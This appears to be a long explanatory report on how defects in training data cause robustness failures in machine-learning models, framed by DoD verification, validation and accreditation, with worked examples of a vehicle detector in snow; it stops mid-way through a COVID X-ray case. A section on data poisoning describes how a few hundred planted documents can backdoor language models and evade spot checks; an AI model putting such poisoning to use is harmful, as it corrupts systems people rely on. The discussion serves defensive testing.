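# Tracing robustness failures in machine learning to training data: how data and model verification, validation and accreditation share the work

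## Background: training data, models and formal approval

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples, known as training data. Faults in the training data can therefore cause faults in the model. A robustness failure occurs when a model performs well on average but unacceptably under some of the conditions in which its owner intends to use it, and the cause sometimes lies in the training data. Finding that cause is partly a technical problem. In a large organisation it is also a question of responsibility, because one group may assess the data while another assesses the finished model.

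The United States Department of Defense calls for both assessments under verification, validation and accreditation, a procedure it has long applied to military simulations. Verification checks that something was built correctly, validation checks that it suits its intended use, and accreditation is the official approval for that use.

### How a supervised model learns

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the steps that turn input into output. In machine learning, the model learns those steps from many examples, with corrective feedback for wrong outputs, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) ("the 2025 guidebook"). In supervised learning, each example has a label, which is its correct answer.

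Take an invented detector that marks vehicles in aerial photographs. All its numbers, here and later, are illustrative. Its developers have 10,000 photographs, and annotators have drawn a box around every vehicle. The developers choose a function f with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the symbol θ covers together. For a photograph x with label y, a loss L(f(x; θ), y) measures how far the function's output lies from the label. Training searches for the θ that makes the average loss over n training examples small:

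J(θ) = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

The learning algorithm computes outputs for some of the photographs, measures the loss, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The objective function, J, is the algorithm's only guidance about what a good output looks like, which is why the Department of Defense advises testers in the 2025 guidebook to find out which objective function the developers chose.

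Because J is an average, a model can perform well overall and still perform badly on some kinds of input. If 100 of 8,000 training photographs show snow, those 100 contribute 1.25 per cent of the terms in the sum, so the algorithm can reduce J a great deal while the detector still misses vehicles in snow. An engineer cannot find the reason for a miss by inspecting the trained model. Vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem. Since there is no faulty line of code to find, engineers suspect the training examples, although the form of the function and the choice of objective also affect the result.

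Developers typically set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data as a test set, according to the 2025 guidebook. Suppose the detector's developers set aside 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs and split the other 8,000 into a training set and a validation set. The algorithm fits its parameters to the training set. The developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model, for instance with more or fewer layers, because scores on the training photographs would overstate how well every version performs on new ones.

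The split between training and validation data can change between runs. In k-fold cross-validation, the developers divide the 8,000 photographs into k parts, train on all but one, score the model on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. With k = 5, each run trains on 6,400 photographs and validates on 1,600. Once the scores stop improving, the developers usually train a final time on all 8,000 before using the test set. Because the test set didn't influence any earlier choice, it gives a fairer estimate of performance on new photographs than the validation scores do. An outside test organisation may hold another, independent test set.

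If the aircraft flew only in summer, all three sets show only summer, however fairly the photographs were split, and a high test score is accurate only for summer. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee study for the Air Force, states more generally that scores during training measure a model against its own body of data, and that they carry over to operations only if that data represents the conditions of deployment. The committee distinguishes soundness (each example is a legitimate input) from completeness (the examples cover the full range of possible inputs) and considers completeness clearly harder to manage.

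"Validation" has two meanings that are often confused. A validation *set* is a portion of the data that developers use to tune a model, while validation for approval is a judgement about whether something suits its intended use. In the 2025 guidebook, a reasonable score on the validation and test sets is evidence for the *verification* of a model. Validating the model also requires that it perform adequately in the real operating environment and for how people plan to use the system. The detector could therefore pass every check against its validation set and still fail validation for a winter mission.

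### Approval for simulations, and why it names a use

The approval procedure comes from modelling and simulation. Officials use simulations of events that nobody can stage at will, such as a ship striking a mine, to make decisions about purchases, plans or training, so they need grounds for relying on the results. Hall and Turner (2025), in *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?*, reduce the three steps to plain questions: did you build the simulation right (verification), did you build the right simulation (validation), and did the user who will depend on it decide to accept it (accreditation)? They insist that verification and validation accumulate evidence gradually, and that a simulation does not change from invalid to valid at any one moment. Accreditation is a decision that the evidence is sufficient to go ahead.

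VV&A covered data from early on. In MIRI's interview *David Cook on the VV&A process*, Cook explains that verifying a simulation means showing that the code correctly translates the design and that the data going into the code match the specification.

A case from mine warfare shows why approval has to be for a specific use. Kollmorgen's *Data Certification in Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Verification and Validation* describes the Joint Countermine Operations System, a simulation of encounters between mines, ships and mine-clearing systems. Its programmers took their figures from tables generated by an established British simulation. For a given type of ship and mine, a table lists the width of the path within which the ship can set off the mine, the probability that it does so, and the probability of damage. In a sample row, a ship travelling at 10 knots has an average probability of 0.85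 of detonating a mine within a path 254 metres wide. The data had a good pedigree, since the US Navy used them in its own publication on mine countermeasures.

When the programmers built the tables into the new simulation, mines went off only at the ship's closest point of approach. Kollmorgen thinks this would most likely produce worst-case damage at every detonation. He calls the simulation "perhaps valid, perhaps not valid", depending on the intended use. For example, a planner who wants a cautious upper estimate of damage might accept the flaw, but an instructor who wants crews to learn when to expect a blast should not. Certifying the simulation as valid without specifying the use would mislead the instructor.

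### Who answered for the data

The same simulation had a second problem. The tables listed ship speeds in steps of 5 knots, so somebody had to decide whether to interpolate for a ship moving at 13 knots. The producer of the tables cannot know how another team's program moves its ships, so even entirely correct data that meet the producer's standards may not fit the user's purpose.

Definitions in the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Master Plan* (1995), which Kollmorgen quotes, divided the certification of data into two tasks. The data producer determined that the data met documented standards, and the application's sponsor, or an agent designated by the sponsor, determined that they were appropriate for the specific simulation. In practice, Kollmorgen reports, many producers ended up doing the users' validation as well, and some programmes ran the finished simulation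 and treated the data as certified if the results looked successful. The second practice has a close counterpart in machine learning, where people can mistake a good test score for proof of good data.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A)* (2003), an earlier edition of the rule discussed here, still specified who was responsible for each task. Data producers were responsible for the quality of their data and had to supply verification and validation reports with it. The organisation in charge of developing and maintaining a simulation was responsible for verifying and validating it, and the organisation that used the results accredited the simulation.

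### Instruction 5000.61 in its 2024 edition

That rule is DoD Instruction 5000.61. Its latest edition, the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), took effect on 17 September 2024. It covers models, simulations and "associated data" that support the Department's processes, products and decisions, including those that contractors develop for it. They must undergo verification and validation throughout their life cycles, and an accreditation authority must approve them for a specific intended use. A statement of that use must describe the class of problems, how the user will apply the model and data, and the kinds of output that will result.

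The amount of work is meant to vary with the importance and risk of the decision. Hall and Turner give the reasoning for a training simulator: if a wrong answer might cost a life, its owner needs a great deal of evidence, and if later training would correct the error anyway, less will do. Some paperwork is compulsory regardless. The 2024 instruction obliges those responsible to record, among other things:

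- the version of the model and data under assessment, and the intended use;
- the requirements and the acceptance criteria;
- the sources and dates of the data;
- the results, with known limitations and risks;
- who made the accreditation decision, and what it was.

The dates and sources of the data are the most useful items on that list for anyone who later has to trace a failure. If a record shows that every photograph was taken between June and August, that explains why none of them show snow.

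The 2024 edition no longer has a separate role for data producers. It places the duties on the heads of the DoD Components (the military departments, defence agencies and similar bodies), who must write their own guidance and assign responsibilities within their organisations. A Component may restore the old split between producer and user, but the instruction does not require it.

### From simulations to trained models

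The 2024 instruction does not mention machine learning, but in the 2025 guidebook the Department interprets the policy as requiring verification, validation and accreditation of the data used to develop and assess a trained AI model, as well as of the model itself. These are called here the "data process" and the "model process". The guidebook's tables assign specific tasks to each.

The extension is not straightforward, because "model" has a different meaning in machine learning. In the instruction, a model is a representation of a system, entity, phenomenon or process, and validating it means determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. A simulated mine is a model in this sense, but the vehicle detector is a fitted function that takes photographs and outputs bounding boxes. The Department of Defense warns about the two uses of the word in the 2025 guidebook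 and calls the distinction important. Validating a trained model therefore means asking whether its performance is adequate for the mission.

The role of the data also changes, which matters more for tracing failures. In a simulation, people usually write the equations or rules, and data supply the values for them. An analyst who doubts a value can change it and rerun the simulation. In a trained model, the data helped determine the function itself, so correcting a label has no effect on the detector until someone retrains it.

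The 2025 guidebook has separate questions about the data. Verification covers whether the data are suitable for training, validating and testing a model at all, which means they must be correct, properly labelled, sufficient in quantity and variety, and free of deliberate tampering. Validation covers whether they are appropriate for the mission, including whether they represent the full range of conditions of the intended use in realistic proportions. Accreditation covers which missions and tests the dataset could serve. The same summer photographs might be approved for a detector used in a desert but refused for one used in Norway.

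The guidebook is advisory, so a programme manager can depart from it without breaking a rule; the binding duty comes from the instruction. The Office of the Director, Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments, which sits under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, published the guidebook in February 2025 for government developmental test teams. Developmental tests take place while a system is being developed and inform both its design and the decision to buy it. The Department of Defense describes the contents as "consensus-based guidance" and calls the document an initial release that it expects to revise.

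The Department of Defense acknowledged in the guidebook that, as of February 2025, it had issued no official guidance on how to comply with the instruction's data requirements for machine learning. For simulation, it had published a dedicated manual in December 2024, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024). Existing frameworks for data may partly fill the gap in guidance for machine learning. Haga, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data Verification Validation and Accreditation for AI Enabled Capabilities* that these frameworks apply to AI, but also find that people often use them ad hoc, which may limit their value for developing and testing AI systems.

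Who accredits data and models is also open, because each Component decides for itself and may or may not give test staff the authority. On this question, the 2025 guidebook only predicts that the test community will insist on accrediting any data reserved for independent testing. Testers may have to negotiate for access to the rest of the data.

Suppose an independent test team discovers that the detector misses most vehicles in snow. The team has the test photographs and scores that prove the failure, but it may never have seen the 8,000 photographs used to build the model or the log of when the aircraft flew. The people who assessed the data have both, but they may have finished their work before the model was trained. This raises the question of who must find a model's failures and who must explain them.

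## What counts as a robustness failure

"Robustness" has several meanings in machine learning, and a model can be robust in one sense but not in another. People need to agree that a failure has happened, and what kind it is, before they search the training data for a cause.

### The definition in the 2025 guidebook

Some technical communities use "robustness" to mean that small changes in the input have little effect on the output, while others mean that performance is still acceptable in the worst case. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook adopts the worst-case meaning. It considers a system robust to the extent that the system avoids unacceptable performance "across the entire mission context", so a system with a good average score can still have a robustness failure.

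The Department of Defense has a separate word, brittleness, for a sharp change in output after a very small change in input. If the vehicle detector marks a truck in one video frame and misses it in the next, although only a few pixels differ, the detector is brittle at that point. If it misses the truck in every frame because snow covers the roof, it still fails, but it isn't brittle because its output is stable. A brittle model can also do its job. For example, the detector's confidence in a truck might jump between 70 and 95 per cent while it still marks the truck in every frame. The distinction affects tracing because the Department assigns the root causes of robustness failure to the data process but gives that process no task under brittleness.

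Robustness tests usually measure performance under changed conditions, on the worst subgroup, or under small deliberate changes to the input. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), in a report on evaluating models for the Department, asks for tests with changed conditions, such as a new sensor, and tests with small changes to individual inputs. In both, it wants "graceful degradation", meaning that performance declines gradually as the data move away from what the model was built for. Worst-subgroup performance is closest to the guidebook's definition if the subgroups cover the whole mission. Tests with small input changes come closest to measuring brittleness.

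### Three formulas for error

Let a test set contain n images. For image number i, xᵢ, yᵢ and f(xᵢ; θ) are the photograph, its label and the detector's output, as in the training formula. The error eᵢ is 0 if the output is right and 1 if it is wrong. Here an output is right if the detector marks every vehicle in the image and nothing else. The average error is

E_avg = (1/n) × [e₁ + … + eₙ]

For the worst-subgroup error, let G be the collection of subgroups that the testers have chosen, g any one of them, and n_g the number of images in g:

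E_sub = the largest value, over all g in G, of (1/n_g) × [the sum of eᵢ over the images in g]

The worst-group error is 1 minus the worst-group accuracy, which *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines as the lowest accuracy among the groups.

The worst error within a small distance of one photograph x with label y is

E_near(x) = the largest value, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of e(f(x + δ; θ), y)

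Here δ (delta) is a change to the photograph, ‖δ‖ is the size of that change, ε (epsilon) is the largest size the testers allow, and e(f(x + δ; θ), y) is the error on the changed photograph, again 0 or 1. E_near is 1 if at least one permitted change makes the output wrong. To measure brittleness instead of error, testers can replace y with the detector's output on the unchanged photograph.

The result of a robustness test depends on how testers measure the size of a change to the input. For a rotation, MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggests the angle. For changes to pixels, a common choice is the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. By that measure, altering 10,000 pixels by one brightness level each and altering a single pixel by 100 levels both have size 100, although only the single-pixel change is visible.

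To measure performance under changed conditions, testers compute the same average error on a second test set and compare it with the original result. If they can grade the change by size, they can also plot performance against size. The Laboratory calls this plot a robustness curve. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) describes synthetic fog whose density depends on a single scattering coefficient.

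### The vehicle detector in snow

An independent test team runs the invented detector on 10,000 new images, of which 400 show snow.

| Condition | Images | Right | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Snow | 400 | 220 | 55% |
| No snow | 9,600 | 9,380 | 97.7% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,600 | 96% |

The average error is 0.04, and the worst-subgroup error for these two subgroups is 0.45. Images with snow are 4 per cent of the total but account for 180 of the 400 errors.

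Suppose the contract requires an overall score of 95 per cent. If s is the share of snow images in the test set, the overall score is about 97.7 − 42.7 × s, in percentage points. The detector passes if the set contains at most 634 snow images. A detector that got every snow image wrong would pass with up to 277. Even a team that scores snow separately can miss the failure if the sample is very small. With five snow images, this detector has about a 5 per cent chance (0.55⁵) of getting all five right.

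The 55 per cent score is an estimate. For a score p on m images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/m), which here is √(0.55 × 0.45/400), or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval is roughly two standard errors either side, or 50 to 60 per cent, so chance cannot explain the gap to 97.7. If the same score came from 22 correct out of 40 images, the interval would be about 40 to 70 per cent. These intervals assume that the images are independent. If all 400 are neighbouring frames from one flight, they contain much less information than 400 separate scenes, and the true uncertainty is larger.

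Comparing many subgroups creates a different problem, because a model will do badly on some of them by chance. Suppose a detector is right 96 per cent of the time under all conditions, and testers divide 1,000 images into 50 subgroups of 20. On average, it will score 85 per cent or less on about two of the subgroups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) reports that, with many groups, the average score on the three worst was a more stable basis for choosing between models than the score on the single worst.

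Published worst-group figures aren't always comparable. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) takes the worst result among four groups for each attribute, then averages those results over all attributes, so the average can hide a very bad result on one attribute.

Snow conditions also vary. For *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)*, Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues (2023) collected drone images of vehicles in falling snow, fresh snow in bright sun, and patchy snow in low light. The dataset has 8,450 annotated frames with 26,313 cars, according to *Vehicle Detection Performance in Nordic Region* (2024). A detector could do well in some of these conditions and fail in others.

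### Why planned tests miss failures

Test planners often use design of experiments, in which they measure performance under a limited number of combinations of conditions and interpolate between them. This suits aircraft because their behaviour mostly changes smoothly and the exceptions, such as speeds near Mach 1, are known from physics. There is usually no such theory to predict where a trained model will fail. The Department of Defense warns that these methods tend to overestimate how predictable such models are and to miss their worst behaviour.

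Suppose the testers fly only over bare ground and complete snow cover. The detector scores 97.7 per cent on bare ground and 90 per cent in complete snow, so interpolation predicts about 94 per cent when snow covers half the ground. But in patchy snow, where the dark gaps are about the size of cars, it scores 40 per cent. These scores are consistent with the table above, since 108 correct out of 120 images with complete cover and 112 out of 280 with patchy cover make 220 out of 400. Dividing the snow images more finely alone raises the worst-subgroup error from 0.45 to 0.60.

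Interpolating a detector's average score over many images may be quite safe along one graded scale. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the average scores of several detectors fell steadily as synthetic corruption became more severe. This doesn't show that interpolation is safe for a single image or for an untested combination of conditions.

### Searching for the worst case

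In search-based testing, the result of each test determines the next one. For the vehicle detector, a simple search could work like this:

1. Start with a photograph in which the detector finds the vehicle.
2. Make several slightly altered versions, for instance darker, rotated or with less contrast.
3. Keep the version in which the detector's confidence in the vehicle falls most.
4. Repeat from that version until the detector misses the vehicle or the changes exceed a set limit.

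This search is greedy because it always takes the best immediate step. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepTest, a tool that combines greedy search with realistic changes in brightness, contrast, position, scale and rotation. Realism matters because a failure on an image that no camera could produce is weak evidence of how the system would perform on the mission. A greedy search can get stuck before it finds a failure, for example if darkness and rotation are harmless separately but cause a miss together.

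MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends reporting performance under both random and worst-case changes, even if no enemy is likely to manipulate the images, because worst-case tests may reveal weaknesses that random ones miss. However, these tests search for bad cases without proving that they have found the worst one, so true worst-case performance may be lower still. Formal methods, which use mathematical proof, can sometimes establish a bound on it. The Department of Defense gives the example of Neurify, a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, though large language models are orders of magnitude larger.

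### An evaluation of search-and-rescue detectors

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested systems that look for missing people in drone images. They took two existing datasets of images shot in calm, clear daylight and applied nine synthetic corruptions, including smoke, rain, dust and low light, at three severities each. With the uncorrupted images, this gave 28 conditions for each dataset, and testing three detectors on both datasets gave 168 combinations.

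Each detector reports a person when its confidence exceeds a threshold. That threshold was set once on clean validation images and then left unchanged, as a rescue team would have to leave it. The main measure was recall, the share of the people present that a detector finds.

On one dataset, none of the three detectors lost more than 11 per cent of its recall in rain. In the most severe low light, which the authors compare to dim dusk, recall fell to zero for all three on both datasets. The collapse also appeared under a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, and across three training seeds. In 300 real night images, the detectors found 2 of the 759 people.

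Smoke and dust are further evidence against interpolation. At the highest severity, they reduced image contrast to almost the same level, yet on one dataset the same detector had a recall of 0.391 in smoke and 0.058 in dust. A tester who used contrast to predict recall in dust from the smoke result would have greatly overestimated it.

This is a preprint whose two authors list a high school as their affiliation, and one of the test sets has only 101 images. The corruptions are mostly synthetic and don't include snow. Training on milder low-light images recovered 0.06 to 0.19 of recall at the severe level, but the gain didn't carry over to real night images, which is a reason for caution about substituting synthetic darkness for real darkness. But the authors released their code and results for every condition, so others can check them. The zero result in low light is too extreme for sampling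 error to explain.

*REOBench* (2025) gives a less dramatic example from Earth observation. The model SatMAE scored 62.30 on clean overhead images and averaged 56.82 across twelve kinds of corruption, but it scored 51.58 on images with altered scale. Even an average over difficult conditions can hide the worst of them.

### Hard cases

If someone gives the vehicle detector an X-ray of a suitcase and it reports a truck, that is a failure under the glossary of the 2025 guidebook, which defines robustness as avoiding unacceptably poor performance "regardless of inputs or mission context". It is not a failure under the Department of Defense's mission-based wording, which is more useful because no dataset can cover every possible input. However, the mission-based wording lets an owner remove a failure by rewriting the intended use. Excluding snow, for example, is honest only if the unit stops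 using the detector when it snows, because the failure remains if the flights continue.

A system can also work correctly when its model fails. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks each input and switches to a simpler, more dependable model if the main one may be unreliable. If the monitor flags snow and the simpler model performs well, the detector has failed but the system hasn't. A report should therefore specify whether it concerns the model or the system.

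A single wild error is harder to classify. Suppose a detector reports a column of twelve tanks in an empty field during a flight, then reports nothing on a second pass. This is expected of a brittle model, because the second pass never produces exactly the same pixels. If the team saved the original file, it can run the same version of the model on it again. If the error recurs, it is a real property of that model, and the testers can search similar images for more errors. If nobody saved the file, the team has very little to investigate beyond the record that the error occurred.

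Failing to reproduce the error doesn't show that it is rare. After 100 independent passes without a false column, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For a detector that processes 2,000 images a day, that would mean about 60 false columns. Whether one such error counts as a robustness failure depends on its consequences, since an analyst counting parked cars can ignore it but a commander choosing targets can't.

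Conditions may also change after approval. The Department of Defense uses "drift" for a decline in performance as the operating environment, the mission or an opponent's behaviour changes. *ProME* (2026) points out that the proportions of groups may change in deployment even if each group stays the same. If the detector moves to a region where half the images show snow, its overall score falls from 96 to about 76 per cent. The move exposes a robustness failure that already existed, because the detector performs exactly as before both in snow and elsewhere.

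In other cases the change is new, for instance when an opponent starts covering trucks with a type of netting that didn't exist when the developers collected their data. If finding those trucks is still part of the intended use, this is also a robustness failure, but it began after approval. Engineers usually look for drift by comparing recent inputs with the original data. They can detect the netting this way, but not a change in the correct answer, such as a new order to count trailers as vehicles, because the photographs look the same as before.

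### What a failure report must record

Whoever finds the failure often has to pass it to people who never saw the test. For the vehicle detector, they need at least:

- the version of the model, its confidence threshold, the exact image files and the raw outputs;
- the intended use and the minimum acceptable score in snow;
- the counts behind the percentages (220 of 400 in snow, 9,380 of 9,600 elsewhere) and their uncertainty;
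- how many subgroups the team compared, and whether it chose snow before or after seeing the scores;
- whether the failure recurred on the saved files, on fresh snow images and, if the developers can supply them, in models trained with other random seeds;
- when the failure first appeared, and the last date on which performance was acceptable;
- the result of a check on the test labels, since wrong labels can make a good model look bad;
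- the altitude, time of day, region and camera for every image.

Some of this can be automatic. Vinaykumar and Kamasani log the code version, configuration, seed and time with every result and archive the raw predictions for each condition.

The conditions that accompany the weather are easy to leave out, and they can reverse its apparent effect. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) reports that detectors using laser scans scored higher as snowfall became heavier. The trend persisted after the researchers filtered the snow out of the scans, so something other than the falling snow must have differed between the recordings. The same could happen with the vehicle detector. If all 400 snow images came from a camera that the unit bought in November, the team has found a failure in snow with the new camera and needs snow-free images from that camera before it can blame the weather.

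## Data defects and how they cause failures

Once testers have shown that the vehicle detector fails in snow, engineers can search the training data for a possible cause. In the 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense groups the main candidates into erroneous, unrepresentative and insufficient data, and also lists problems such as faulty scaling and outdated data. These defects cause failures in different ways, so the pattern of test errors often suggests which one is present. But two defects can produce the same pattern, so proving that a defect caused a failure takes further evidence.

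### Erroneous data

Erroneous data include corrupt files, wrong labels, missing fields and deliberate tampering. Wrong labels do the most harm when concentrated in one condition. For example, the detector's annotators might barely be able to see vehicles under snow and fail to draw a box around 60 per cent of them.

Let p be the confidence that the detector assigns to a snow-covered vehicle, and let q be the share of such vehicles that the annotators missed. A common loss for this kind of output is −log p if the label has a box and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't. If the detector cannot tell these vehicles apart, its average loss on them is

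−(1 − q) × log p − q × log(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = 1 − q. With q = 0.6, the annotators boxed 40 per cent of the snow-covered vehicles, and training pushes the confidence towards 0.4. A detector that marks only objects with confidence above 0.5 then marks none of these vehicles.

If the annotators had instead missed 10 per cent of the vehicles in every kind of photograph, the detector's confidence would settle near 0.9 and it would still mark the vehicles. These harmless errors would far outnumber the harmful ones in the snow photographs. Snow photographs make up only 1.25 per cent of the training set, so if they contain as many vehicles per photograph as the rest, missing 60 per cent of the vehicles in them affects 0.75 per cent of all vehicles.

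On a carefully labelled test set, the detector therefore misses a cluster of vehicles in snow, many with confidence values just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would recover many of these vehicles. It would help much less if the detector could not tell a snow-covered vehicle from the ground around it.

Missing fields can cause failures through the values that developers fill in, which are often averages. For example, some detectors also take the aircraft's altitude as an input, because it indicates how large a vehicle should look. Suppose the altitude is missing mainly from mountain flights, which passed 300 metres above the ground, and the developers enter the overall average of 1,000 metres. The detector then learns the wrong vehicle size for mountains. Its errors cluster on the records that lacked an altitude, but testers can only see this if the dataset still shows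 which values the developers filled in.

### Deliberately corrupted data

In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in a training set. One possible aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so the model performs normally on them and testers may miss the backdoor, even if they check results for subgroups as well as the average.

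Earlier research assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. As few as 250 could create a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up less than a twentieth as large a share of its training data (Davies and Gal, 2025).

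Anthropic limits the result to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The figure of 250 also comes from language models, so it doesn't carry over to an image detector. But the result undermines the idea that a very small proportion of bad data must be harmless, and it suggests that random spot checks could easily miss such data. If 250 documents in a collection of 10 million were malicious, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one.

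### Unrepresentative data

Every example in a dataset can be correct while the mixture is wrong. The snow photographs show how a small share leads to a failure. The average loss J splits into a part for snow and a part for everything else:

J(θ) = 0.0125 × J_snow(θ) + 0.9875 × J_other(θ)

The second weight is 79 times the first, so a change to the parameters that reduces the loss on snow lowers J only if it raises the loss elsewhere by less than one seventy-ninth as much. Suppose that marking pale, low-contrast rectangles as vehicles would cut the average loss on snow by 0.40 but raise the loss elsewhere by 0.006 through false alarms on pale roofs. The first effect changes J by −0.0050 and the second by about +0.0059. J rises slightly, so training moves away from a change that would have removed much of the failure in snow.

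The data only partly explain this failure, because the developers also chose to minimise an average. The Department of Defense notes that developers can adjust the objective to improve worst-case performance if they accept a worse average. If they counted each snow photograph 79 times, for example, snow would have as much weight as all the other conditions together.

Data preparation can also make a rare condition rarer in the training data. Removing outliers is a normal part of cleaning numerical data, but a program that discards unusually bright images may discard most of the images of snow.

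Too many examples of something can cause the opposite error. In what the 2025 guidebook calls "giraffing", a model reports giraffes in pictures that contain none because its training data had too many pictures with giraffes and too few without. Suppose 90 per cent of the training photographs contain a vehicle. For a blurred photograph that gives no evidence either way, the confidence that minimises the loss is 0.9, the same as that share, by the same arithmetic as for the missing boxes. If only 10 per cent of the photographs in operation contain a vehicle, about nine in ten of the detector's alarms on these blurred photographs are false.

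A test set with the same mixture hides most of the problem. Only 100 of 1,000 test photographs would be empty, and false alarms on 30 of them would add 3 percentage points to the overall error rate. In operation, where 90 per cent of photographs are empty, the same detector would raise a false alarm on 27 per cent of all photographs. Testers need a separate score for empty scenes to find giraffing.

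### Synthetic data

Developers who lack photographs of a condition sometimes make them, for instance by pasting trucks from summer photographs onto snowy fields. The Department of Defense lists the quality of such synthetic data under unrepresentative data. A model learns whatever statistical relationships in the training data best predict the labels, and these help in operation only if they also hold in real data. The Department warns that developers and operators typically don't know in advance which relationships will be most predictive. They therefore can't list them all and check that the synthetic images reproduce each one.

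Every truck in the pasted photographs might have a crisp outline, whereas a real truck in snow has a blurred outline and often leaves wheel tracks. A detector trained on the pasted images could rely on the crisp outline and never learn to use the tracks. It might then score 96 per cent on synthetic snow and 50 per cent on real snow. The Department of Defense advises testers to watch for this kind of gap during training.

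It also suggests comparing real and synthetic data through principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. A clear difference between the two sets of directions suggests a flaw in how the developers generated the images. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the images are sound, because a flaw such as a crisp outline changes few pixels and may not affect the main directions. The rescue detectors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained on synthetic darkness are a real example of the risk.

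### Insufficient data

A condition can be rare in a dataset and still have plenty of examples. If 1.25 per cent of 800,000 training photographs showed snow, there would be 10,000 examples of it. The vehicle detector's training set has only 100 snow photographs, and if they all come from one flight, they may show the same few vehicles. Counting each photograph 79 times gives snow more weight in the average but adds no new vehicles, lighting or terrain.

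When there are few examples, many different functions fit them equally well. A detector with millions of parameters may get all 100 snow photographs right by fitting incidental details, such as the shape of a particular snowdrift. Chance partly determines which of these functions training produces, and their outputs on new photographs can differ widely. The Department of Defense notes that extremely wrong outputs are not unusual in machine learning, especially for inputs far from the centre of the data.

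This leaves two traces. The first is that the detector scores much higher on the snow photographs used in training than on new ones. If it did badly on both, engineers would suspect the low weight of snow in the average, or wrong labels. The second is that scores in snow vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. Five such runs might score 41, 48, 55, 63 and 68 per cent in snow, but all between 97 and 98 per cent elsewhere.

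### Faulty scaling and outdated data

Before training, developers usually normalise the data, which means converting them to consistent units and putting the inputs on comparable scales. If some crews logged altitude in feet and others in metres, and developers don't convert the entries, 1,000 can mean 1,000 metres or about 305 metres. The detector then cannot learn one correct relationship between altitude and how large a vehicle appears, and its errors differ between crews for no reason visible in the photographs.

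Scaling can also go wrong after training. Suppose the developers divided all pixel values by 255, the maximum for their 8-bit camera, so that every input lay between 0 and 1. A new 12-bit camera produces values up to 4,095, so the same division gives inputs up to about 16. The detector's outputs on images from this camera may be close to arbitrary, whatever the scene. Here the training data are sound, and engineers can fix the fault in the software that prepares the images, without retraining.

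Outdated data were correct when collected, but conditions have since changed, for example because opponents now cover their trucks with a new type of netting. The model's score on the original test set stays the same because those photographs are as old as the training data, but its score on recent photographs falls. Testers can see this decline by sorting their results by photograph date, if the dates were recorded.

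### Shortcut learning

A model can learn the wrong feature even when the labels are correct, the examples plentiful and every condition well represented. If nearly every vehicle in the training photographs is on a road, and the photographs without vehicles show open country, a detector can achieve a low loss by responding to roads. In operation, such a detector misses trucks parked in fields and reports vehicles on empty roads.

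This is shortcut learning, which *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines as exploiting correlations that are predictive in the training data but have no causal relation to the task. Average loss does not protect against it, because if a road predicts the label as well as the vehicle does, a function that detects roads has the same loss as one that detects vehicles, and training may produce whichever is easier to reach. The 2025 guidebook's list of defects has no separate entry for shortcuts. The nearest match is in data validation, where the Department of Defense asks whether categories and situations occur together in the data as often as they do in reality.

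Many of the known cases come from medical images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists cases involving the hospital where an X-ray was taken, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, a surgeon's pen marks on skin, and chest drains. Chest drains treat a collapsed lung, so a model that responds to the drain can appear to detect the condition while missing untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

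### The COVID-19 X-ray study

In the first year of the pandemic, several research groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined how such models worked. They had noticed that the groups took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources, even one with no medical relevance, would predict the diagnosis almost perfectly.

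In their October 2020 preprint, DeGrave and colleagues describe two datasets they built. Dataset I followed common practice, combining 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital with 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, 312 of which showed COVID-19. Dataset II was meant to be cleaner because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several.

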